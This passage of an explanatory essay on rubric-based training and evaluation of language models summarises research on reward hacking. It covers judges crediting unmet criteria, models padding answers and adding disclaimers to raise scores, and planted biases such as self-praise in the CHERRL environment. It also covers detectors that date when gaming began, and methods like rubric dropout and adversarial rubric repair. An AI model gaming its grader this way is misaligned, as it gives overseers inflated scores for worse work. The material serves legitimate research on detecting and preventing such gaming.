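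The share of false credit can rise without the answers getting worse, because it also grows when the model runs out of real improvements to make. But with the weak judge, scores on HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel marked, rose from 21.4 per cent before training to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With the strong judge, they reached 31.9 at step 350 and were still 31.6 at step 450.

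The panel can be wrong too. Its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with medical and science experts, tested on a separate set of answers the experts had marked. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o-mini about 75. The gap of four to six points between GPT-4o-mini and the panel on these ordinary answers accompanied a very different course in training. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference in training could be chance, though the same pattern appeared in both fields.

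#### Three kinds of mistake

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had one language model describe what went wrong in each case and another sort the descriptions into three types. The last column shows how each type might occur with the bus report:

| Type of mistake | Share of cases | What the judge does | Possible example |
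|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction | 36.0% | Accepts part of a criterion that has several requirements | The criterion asks for purchase prices and running costs, and the report gives only prices |
| Implicit treated as explicit | 34.6% | Credits something the answer never states | The criterion asks why the council should wait, and the report recommends waiting without giving a reason |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepts a related idea, or the right general topic | The criterion asks for the cost of a new power connection, and the report discusses electricity tariffs |

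The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. A stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

The most common mistake, at 32.9 per cent of cases, was to accept a criterion as met when the work satisfied only one of its two requirements. This supports the advice in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* to give each criterion only one requirement, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether splitting the criteria would have helped. Splitting them wouldn't do much about the other two types of mistake, which can occur with a criterion of any size.

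A hard fail depends on the same judge. Suppose the judge always detects an agent's invented sources when they have absurd titles, but never when they look like ordinary transport reports. Training with a hard fail will stop the agent from inventing the first kind but not the second. The number of reports the judge flags will fall to zero, and the council could easily conclude that the agent has stopped inventing sources.

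#### A warning sign without a second judge

Grading every criterion with three expensive models costs too much for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs only the model in training. They put the rubric in the prompt and had the model write ten answers to each question. They then calculated the probability the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric as it would with it.

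In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop earlier.

The panel also scored answers far higher when the model could see the rubric. Even before training, the model with the rubric earned 75 per cent of the available reward in medicine and 65 per cent in science. Without it, the models trained with the weak judge never got above about 38 per cent in medicine and 36 per cent in science. This is another reason for the council to include its rubric in the request.

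A developer can use the gap to detect when a model is no longer learning anything useful from a judge, but not to find faults in the rubric, because the gap measures progress towards answers written for that rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

For the second route, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. (The counts in the paper's appendix, which leave out ties, work out at 86.3 and 82.2 per cent.)

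Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers covered more but were worse in every other respect, and they had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so a more capable judge would probably not have removed the conflict between them.

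The judges without a rubric still had instructions to count false claims and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's short answers, and a different prompt might have produced a smaller majority. No doctors compared these pairs, and model judges disagreed about longer answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

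#### Credit for adding things

The researchers suggest this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded the model for including things. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check for each one. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria that check whether statements are true, or that forbid something, carried 8.6 per cent, and the rest fitted neither group.

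| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement appears | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A safety disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All criteria that reward presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Statements are correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| All criteria for correctness or absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

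Disclaimers improved most, and they are among the easiest things to add, because a sentence telling the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

This imbalance is hard to avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but can't list every way an answer might mislead, ramble or overstate its case. Someone writing a rubric for the bus report would think to require charging costs long before they thought to penalize an irrelevant section on the history of the diesel engine.

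Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found that answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false showed no such relationship, so the extra errors seem to have come with the extra claims. They are still bad for a patient who acts on one of them. The researchers call this evidence correlational. Establishing the cause would require changing the balance of the criteria and training the model again, which they leave to later work.

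The comparison was repeated on HealthBench, where presence criteria carry less of the weight (76.1 per cent). Judges with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5 per cent of the untied pairs, compared with 27.8 per cent on the original questions. This fits the explanation, since a more balanced rubric should come closer to an overall judgement. The trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench and by 1.02 on the original questions. The better balance can't explain this difference, because both results come from the same model, trained on the same unbalanced rubrics.

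*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up separate criteria, and both causes could be at work.

The council's own rubric is more balanced. Four of its eight criteria reward including specific content: a comparison over the same years, the cost of chargers, a discussion of the longest routes, and a recommendation on the first page. If the two criteria in each dimension count equally, these four carry 45 per cent of the weight. The word limit also caps how much an agent can gain by adding material.

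The council's hard fail for invented sources would not catch the prices from 2015. A hard fail stops only the failures that someone has named and that the judge can see. It can be very effective against those, so it matters how early a developer can find out which failures to name.

### Planting a bias to see what happens

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when gaming began or which weakness in the judge allowed it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment, CHERRL, in which the experimenter chooses the weakness. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a planted feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus if it finds one:

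- Training score = rubric score + 0.5 × b, where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't

The model learns from the total, but the researchers can follow the two parts separately. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one from HealthBench, with four planted preferences. They counted gaming as having begun when the total had pulled away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. The table gives the training step at which this happened:

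| Planted preference | Instruction tasks | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words or phrases | 116 | 91 |
| A warm, well-wishing tone | No gaming | 68 |
| A fixed format | 301 | No gaming |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

How soon the model found a bonus depended on how the rewarded feature related to good work. Early in training, successful answers were about as likely as unsuccessful ones to contain the favoured words or tone, and the model found those bonuses quickly. The odds of self-praise were only a little over half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the model took far longer to discover that it raised the score. Wang and colleagues think a feature spreads sooner when training is already reinforcing the answers that contain it. The pattern held when they made the bonus smaller or larger, but it is based on only six cases of gaming.

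If that's right, the first tricks to spread are those that look most like ordinary good writing, such as a friendly closing line. A rubric writer would also be least likely to forbid these.

Some planted biases did more damage than others. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, which was worse than no training. Training with the bonuses for words and tone gave scores of 44.4 and 43.2, respectively, which a developer could have mistaken for modest progress.

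#### Finding the start of gaming from the logs

Wang and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could find the starting point from the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, which a developer would normally have. Their detector compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the trick is, measures how common it is at different steps, and narrows down when it took hold.

Over the six runs with gaming, the best version's estimates were off by 120 steps in total, an average of 20 per run. Claude Code with various models, given the same logs but no specialised tools, was off by 198 to 420 steps in total. Simpler monitors, which read a few answers and the model's written reasoning at fixed intervals, missed the gaming completely in three of the six runs. Showing them the scores didn't help. The best detector cost about five cents a run.

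All six of these runs contained gaming, so the comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted trick, a fairly simple pattern in the text, while real judges have many weaknesses at once. If an agent gradually learned to choose convenient evidence, there would be no specific phrase to count.

The detector was more reliable at identifying when a trick began than at explaining what it was. In the health run where the agent praised its own answers, one version of the detector placed the start within one step of the reference point but misidentified the trick as a formatting template. A developer who added a hard fail based on that diagnosis would have banned the template instead of the self-praise. Somebody should read a sample of the suspicious answers before adding a hard fail.

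### Rewarding a different part of the rubric each time

A model has time to learn a shortcut partly because every training step rewards the same criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step and calculates the reward from the rest. A tidy but empty summary that satisfies "well organised" then earns credit for it only on some steps. The method scores all answers to the same question on the same criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with each other. Evaluation always uses the whole rubric.

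They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the models' answers to questions outside the training set. In ordinary training of the largest model on medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 by step 600, and late in training every answer ran to the length limit.

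These are the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Model and field | All criteria | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Leaving out criteria helped in most cases and never lowered the average at these rates. When the researchers left out 60 per cent of the criteria with the largest medical model, the score fell to 27.7, slightly below ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than ordinary training, at 27.0, perhaps because those were the criteria the model was learning to game.

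Rubrics often contain near-copies of the same requirement, and leaving out one copy doesn't help if another still counts towards the score. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5 per cent of the time. A version called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out the whole group, which raises that chance to 50 per cent. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than the basic method in the six comparisons that Yang and colleagues report.

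Chance could account for much of this. The researchers ran nearly every configuration once, except for the 4B medical model with half the criteria left out, which they trained twice. The first run scored 26.2 and the second 23.1, about the same as ordinary training. That three-point difference is larger than most of the gains in the table, although the gains of six and seven points for the largest science model are harder to attribute to chance.

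Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half the criteria left out, the largest science model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in ordinary training. A developer who could have a stronger judge check the model occasionally would have done better to stop ordinary training near step 200, when the score was 67.5, than to use dropout and continue to step 600.

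Random omission is poorly suited to a hard fail. If the council's rule against invented sources were left out of half the training steps, the model would not be penalised for inventing a source on those steps, so the rule would have to apply throughout. Yang and colleagues mention criteria that are never left out, but they haven't tried them. A permanent rule also has a weakness. If the judge misses plausible fake titles, the model can learn to exploit that at every step. Randomly omitting criteria can make the rest of the rubric harder to game, but a permanent hard fail still needs a reliable check, such as a program that searches for the document.

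### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a requirement that nobody wrote. Another group, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training starts. Their system, RubricArmor, has language models attack a rubric and then repair it:

1. An attacker writes a bad answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion.
2. A verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks, and a quality judge checks that it really has a serious defect.
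3. A repair agent changes the rubric so that it catches the defect.
4. The verifier marks the bad answer again. The system accepts the change if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria have survived.

In one example, the question is about the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the added claim. The system runs up to seven rounds of attacks and stops early if three rounds in a row lead to no accepted change.

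The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and counted how often the rubrics scored the better answer higher. RubricArmor averaged 77.1 per cent over nine sets of pairs, compared with 74.0 for the best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*, and 70.1 for rubrics that a language model wrote straight from the question. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one group of tests, so the gain came mostly from better criteria.

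The average fell to 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects rather than writing out a bad answer, perhaps because some of the repairs addressed faults that no answer would have and penalised good work instead. The average was 72.8 per cent when the attacker wrote answers that satisfied the rubric but didn't try to make them bad.

The researchers also used the rubrics to train three small models, and RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. Its lead was sometimes small. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B won 42.4 per cent of comparisons after training with RubricArmor, 42.2 per cent with the next best method and 40.0 per cent before training. *Rubric Armor* treats its good results on the length-adjusted measures as indirect evidence of less gaming. The evidence is indirect because better answers on a benchmark don't show which tricks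 the models stopped using.

The method's main weakness is its quality judge. In the main experiments, one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, served as the attacker, quality judge, repair agent and reviewer. If that model doesn't detect a defect, the rubric will never cover it. The attacker also gets only a few attempts at each rubric, whereas a model in training may generate millions of answers.

A repaired rubric doesn't contain a hard fail, because the system accepts a change as soon as the bad answer loses any marks. With five equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails the new one can still score 80 per cent, which is reasonable for a small defect but much too lenient for an invented source. The attacks are still a good way to find candidates for hard fails, if a person decides which defects are serious enough. Automatically making every defect a hard fail would be risky, because unreliable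 ones can do harm, as they did in *CARE*.

The council could try a simple version in an afternoon by asking an agent for the worst report that would still get full marks, then looking for what makes it bad. An agent that tried hard would probably find the old prices.

### Adding criteria as the model changes

Some loopholes appear only as a model's behaviour changes during training, so an attack on the original rubric may miss them. Mahmoud and colleagues explain two methods as responses to this limit of rubrics written in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of answers during training and draws new criteria from the differences. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies evolving rubrics to models that write long research reports, a task much closer to the council's than writing a single medical answer.

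Wang and colleagues call the two approaches dynamic rubrics and negative constraints, and think both can help reduce gaming. Negative constraints would also address the shortage of criteria that forbid something. *Rubric Armor* objects that comparison-based methods depend on whatever answers are available and don't search for ones that exploit the rubric. This objection is weaker if the answers come from a model that has already begun to game its judge, because comparing them may then expose the trick, unless both answers in a pair use it.

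An evolving rubric shortens the time between a new fault and a hard fail against it, but the model may already have been rewarded for the fault over many steps. Changing the rules midway needn't disturb GRPO, as long as all the answers in a group are scored by the same rules. However, scores from different stages of training are no longer comparable. If the council added a hard fail for old prices halfway through, the average score would drop at once, even if the reports were as good as the day before. To track real progress, the council would have to score early and late reports with the same held-out criteria.

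## Choosing the dimensions and the part human judgement plays

Held-out criteria can reveal a drop in some quality only if someone thought to write a criterion for it. The council's rubric, for example, has no criterion for how candidly a report describes the uncertainty in its findings, so over months of training an agent could drop every caveat from its reports without losing marks.

In models from both economics and computer science, scoring some parts of a job can make the unscored parts worse.

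### Paying for part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers whose employers can measure only some of their tasks. In one example, a homeowner hires a builder to remodel a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The homeowner must decide whether the contract should include a bonus for finishing on time.

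Their answer depends on these assumptions:

- an hour of work costs the builder the same effort whichever task it goes to
- the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and doesn't mind how to divide it
- the unmeasured work is essential, so without it the job is worth nothing, however punctual the builder is

Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. Only time spent on finishing sooner would earn the bonus, so even a small one would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. Suppose the value of the job is the square root of the product of the hours of careful work and the hours spent on finishing sooner. A builder who works 40 hours for a fixed wage and divides them equally produces a value of 20. With a bonus, the builder might work 50 hours but would spend none of them on careful work, so the value would be 0.

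The case against a bonus is weaker when the tasks compete less. In another example, schools pay teachers by their students' test scores in basic skills, but no test measures higher-order thinking. If the teacher is neutral about risk and would teach some of both anyway, the formula for the best bonus rate reduces to:

- Bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × k

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the same for thinking skills, and k is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best rate is 0.5 when k is 0.5 and 0 when k is 1. If work on basic skills makes teaching thinking skills easier, k is negative, and a k of −0.5 raises the best rate to 1.5.

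This theory fits language models only loosely, because they don't get tired or earn a wage. But training does shift a model's behaviour towards whatever earns reward, and different qualities can compete for space in an answer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical answers became less appropriate as they covered more of the rubric, as one would expect if k were positive. Writing improved on both counts, which would fit a negative k, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

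Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the job so that one worker has strong incentives and does the tasks that are easy to measure, while another does the rest. The council could similarly score one agent strictly on collecting prices, then have a second agent use those prices to write a recommendation for councillors to judge.

### Optimising some of what people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse an AI system whose score covers only some of the attributes people care about. They assume that people always prefer more of each attribute, that the score rises with every attribute it includes, and that all the attributes draw on limited resources. The system changes the world step by step until it can't raise the score further.

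Their first theorem is that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could raise its score by lowering that attribute and moving the freed resources to a scored one, so it would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system uses up its spare resources before it takes any from the omitted attributes:

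| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the total value rises and then falls below its starting point. Someone watching only the score would have no reason to stop at the middle stage.

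How much people lose depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. A second theorem gives two conditions under which total value drops below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for each level of value, the possible states that reach it must lie within a bounded range. The second condition holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it takes.

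Someone who can't measure candour precisely may still recognise a report that has none, so a threshold that fails such reports outright would stop candour from disappearing entirely. But the council can set that threshold only if it has thought of candour in the first place.

The theorems don't apply if the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, but it is hard to make a system preserve attributes that nobody has listed. People can also change the score while the system runs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that value will rise if people regularly switch the score to the attributes that matter most at that moment, the system moves slowly enough between changes, and it never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. Without that last condition, the only way to rule out a loss is to turn the system off immediately.

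An agent that stops early may also avoid the harm. After three rounds of revision, the bus report's score and value could still be rising together, whereas long training is more likely to continue past the point where they do.

### Decisions that no formula makes

Updating the score works only if people know what matters most to them and notice when it changes. The council has already made several such choices for its rubric, and a reasonable person could have made each of them differently:

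| Decision | The council's choice | A defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Which dimensions exist | Accuracy, reasoning, coverage, clarity | Add candour about uncertainty |
| Their weights | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15, which puts Report A ahead in the weighted sum |
| Where a threshold lies | 6 for accuracy | 5, which Report B would reach |
| What deserves a hard fail | An invented source, or no answer | Prices more than five years old as well |
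| Whose view settles a dispute | The transport officer who wrote the rubric | The councillors who will vote on the buses |

The council can calculate which report wins under each set of weights, or how many good reports a threshold would reject. But it has to judge whether keeping out a bad report is worth rejecting a quarter of the good ones, and that depends on what a bad decision about 40 buses would cost and who would pay for it.

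#### Why faults are easier to name

Hard fails are usually easier to agree on than a description of excellent work. *Evaluating Designs*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's grading guidance for a data visualisation course, sorts design choices into bad, ugly, good and splendid. A grader can usually identify a bad choice, such as a tree map (a chart that divides a whole into parts) for data that aren't parts of a whole, but the difference between good and splendid is often a matter of taste.

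This is one teacher's experience, not a measurement, but it has a plausible explanation. A fault often breaks a rule that somebody can state without seeing the work. Excellence depends more on how the parts fit together. The course reserves "splendid" for clever choices that go beyond the obvious, and a rubric writer is unlikely to have foreseen them. For web design, Rajasekaran named some faults, such as purple gradients over white cards, and used scored examples to convey the rest of a personal taste.

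Recognising a fault is still easier than predicting one. A councillor who saw that a report used prices from 2015 would object at once, but might not have thought to forbid them in advance.

### How far experts agree

If one person's taste seems too narrow to base a rubric on, the council could consult several experts. HealthBench shows how much agreement to expect when experts apply the same written criteria.

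*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. In most of the 29,511 cases, two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Since 77 per cent of cases passed, two people who passed answers at random at that rate would disagree about 35 per cent of the time. The physicians agreed more often than that, but their agreement rate was closer to chance than to unanimity.

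Physicians disagreed least often on criteria about how an answer expresses uncertainty (19.2 per cent of cases) and most often on criteria about whether it asks for missing information (30.0 per cent). They disagreed on 25.8 per cent of cases for emergency referrals, even though failing to send a patient to hospital in an emergency is an obvious candidate for a hard fail. They may all agree that the fault is serious but disagree about whether a particular answer contains it.

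The council probably couldn't remove much of the disagreement by replacing an unusually strict or lenient judge. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 per cent and the remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

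Missing information made more difference. A separate group process had labelled some of the conversations by their type of uncertainty:

| Conversation | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

So physicians could agree on how to judge an answer even when the medical question had no settled answer. They disagreed more when they had to guess at the patient's situation. These labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so better information would help, but most of the disagreement would remain. For the bus report, the council can at least tell its judges how long the longest daily route is, so they don't each assume a different distance.

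Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because individual physicians judge inconsistently. The HealthBench data can't show how much, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

The data also only weakly support the idea that people agree more readily about faults. Physicians disagreed in 1.9 per cent of cases where the answers nearly always passed, and in 38.5 per cent where they passed less than half the time. Borgohain and Mariathas fit a curve to the results and conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. But they measured quality by the same verdicts, so part of this pattern results from the way they measured it. The group with the lowest pass rates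 also mixes bad answers with borderline ones.

Disagreement between physicians also limits how well any judge can do. OpenAI's original tests found agreement of 55 to 75 per cent between physicians, and the same range between physicians and a model judge. A model that disagrees with one physician may be wrong, or it may have given the judgement another physician would have given.

#### Agreeing on what to write

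People can disagree even more when writing criteria than when applying them. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues had one expert draft each request and its criteria. A second expert reviewed and revised them with the first until both approved, and a third made a final independent check. The project took more than 2,800 hours, about 28 per request. The experts chose subjects they were familiar with but weren't necessarily specialists in them.

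The procedure produces one agreed rubric for each request, which doesn't show whether the three experts would have written the same criteria independently or what they argued about. The council could learn more by having two officers write separate lists before comparing them. If an item is on only one list, either one officer overlooked it or the two disagree about what the report is for.

### Changing the criteria while grading

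Even one person's criteria may change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals who build products with language models as they designed an evaluation for a task, extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants could edit. The participants then marked outputs good or bad while the tool wrote automatic checks and selected those that best matched their marks.

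The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five participants wanted to add a criterion when they met a new type of bad output, but they had to finish the process in the tool and start a new one to do so. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common such outputs were, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

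Another participant noticed that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to decide whether a name from a hashtag should count at all. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. A third participant wanted the tool to leave out names that appeared only as hashtags, while a fourth wanted the name without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and suited only one of them.

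Drift can mean that people are learning what they need, or that they are getting used to poor work. The study doesn't show which of these explains the change from "all" to "most". It was also small, with sessions of about an hour on a task the researchers supplied. Still, people who write a rubric before seeing any output should expect to revise it. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

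The study is also relevant to hard fails. One participant objected to a single error tolerance for all the checks, because some criteria could fail occasionally while others "must absolutely pass". Another gave a bad mark to an output they didn't believe was bad, only to be consistent with earlier marks. Fixing a rule too early can therefore distort the later judgements that might have corrected it.

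OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a much larger process that also starts from outputs. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, noting, for instance, where a response sounds too confident or leaves out important context. Their feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria.

The council could read ten drafts from different agents before it settles its rubric. If it changes a criterion later, it should write down why and mark the earlier reports again. It should be most careful about relaxing a hard-fail rule that every draft has broken. That could mean the rule is unreasonable, or only that none of the agents can follow it.

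### How HealthBench came to penalise length

OpenAI publicly made this kind of revision to HealthBench, which originally had no general penalty for length. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria that earn points. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that extra length can raise scores without making answers more useful or safer, and introduces length-adjusted scores.

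OpenAI set the length adjustment by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity and fitting a straight line relating score to answer length. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score. On the main HealthBench test, longer answers lose 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above that length, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' own uses, the rate is 1.47 points per 500 characters.

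OpenAI also recalculated the scores of its earlier models:

| Model | Average length in characters | HealthBench score | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 went from first place to last. The physicians' criteria were the same in both columns, so the change in order came entirely from a decision about length that OpenAI made after publishing scores for earlier models.

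OpenAI's change to the scoring of its own benchmark moved its newest model, GPT-5.5, from fourth place to third, still behind two older models. A company making such a change might be tempted to favour its newest product, but OpenAI published both sets of scores and the average lengths, so readers who disagree with the adjustment can ignore it.

The calculation didn't remove the need for judgement. Running models at different verbosity settings measures how much length tends to raise the score, which is a reasonable basis for cancelling that advantage, but it doesn't measure how much patients or clinicians dislike long answers. People also had to choose 2,000 characters as the neutral length and make the penalty linear. If the same formula were applied to single answers, a 100-character reply would start with a bonus of more than 11 points, which a model could learn to exploit if the score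 were used as a reward in training.

The council's 6,000-word limit doesn't penalize length until the limit is reached, whereas OpenAI's adjustment penalizes each extra sentence. A fixed limit suits a council that knows how much its members will read, but a per-sentence penalty is more suitable for a test in which the right length varies by question.

### Ways to avoid writing the rubric

With so many choices to make, the council might look for a method that makes them automatically. Each of the methods below removes some of the work and moves some of the judgement elsewhere:

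| Method | What people no longer have to do | Where their judgement moves |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the dimensions from preferences | Name the dimensions and set weights beforehand | Who states the preferences, and which pairs of reports they compare |
| Have a model propose criteria | Write the first draft | Noticing what the draft leaves out |
| Take criteria from expert publications | Ask experts about each question | Which publications count, and whether they fit the reader's needs |
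| Compare whole pieces of work | Write criteria, weights and thresholds | Each judge's private weighing of the work |

#### Inferring dimensions from preferences

People can often say which of two reports they prefer before they can say why. A developer who collects enough of these preferences can train a model to predict them, or look for the qualities that distinguish the preferred reports.

We can learn very little from one choice, though. If councillors prefer Report A to Report B, they may be giving accuracy and reasoning more than two-thirds of the weight, which would put Report A ahead in a weighted sum. Or they may use the rubric's weights but reject any report with an invented source. To tell a heavy weight from a hard fail, someone has to show them a report that is outstanding except for an invented source, and whoever designs that comparison must already have thought of the hard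 fail.

The method also can't find a quality that never varies in the examples. If no report in the collection discusses uncertainty candidly, the councillors' choices will contain no sign that they value candour.

#### Letting a model propose the criteria

Eight of the nine participants in the EvalGen study were pleased that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and one said the suggestions cured writer's block. Participants usually deleted some criteria and added one or two of their own. But a good list of criteria didn't guarantee that the tool would apply them as its users meant. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average rating of only 3.8 for how well the finished checks matched their own marks.

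Sharma and colleagues avoided model-written drafts, reasoning that people who only review a draft may become anchored to it. A reviewer can easily strike out a bad criterion, but nothing in the draft prompts them to add a missing one. Sharma and colleagues don't report an experiment that measures this anchoring effect.

*Rubric Armor* confirms that omissions weaken model-written rubrics, since attacking and repairing the rubrics made them better at picking the stronger of two answers. In the same test, Yang and colleagues found that three smaller models specially trained to write rubrics did worse (63.9 to 68.5 per cent) than a general model that wrote them straight from the question (70.1 per cent), so such training doesn't ensure a better rubric. A criterion in one faulty rubric asked for a definition of convergence without stating what the definition had to contain, and a wrong definition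 got full marks.

All of these rubrics came from language models, so the comparison doesn't show whether a person would have written better ones. It still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide which answer is better before the test is run. The results of Gunjal and colleagues suggest where people can help most. Their model-written rubrics led to better training when the model could see a reference answer while writing them, and removing the items about mistakes it had tried to anticipate made no difference. It would be sensible for a model to draft the ordinary requirements and for the council to supply good examples and decide on the hard fails.

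#### Taking criteria from what experts have published

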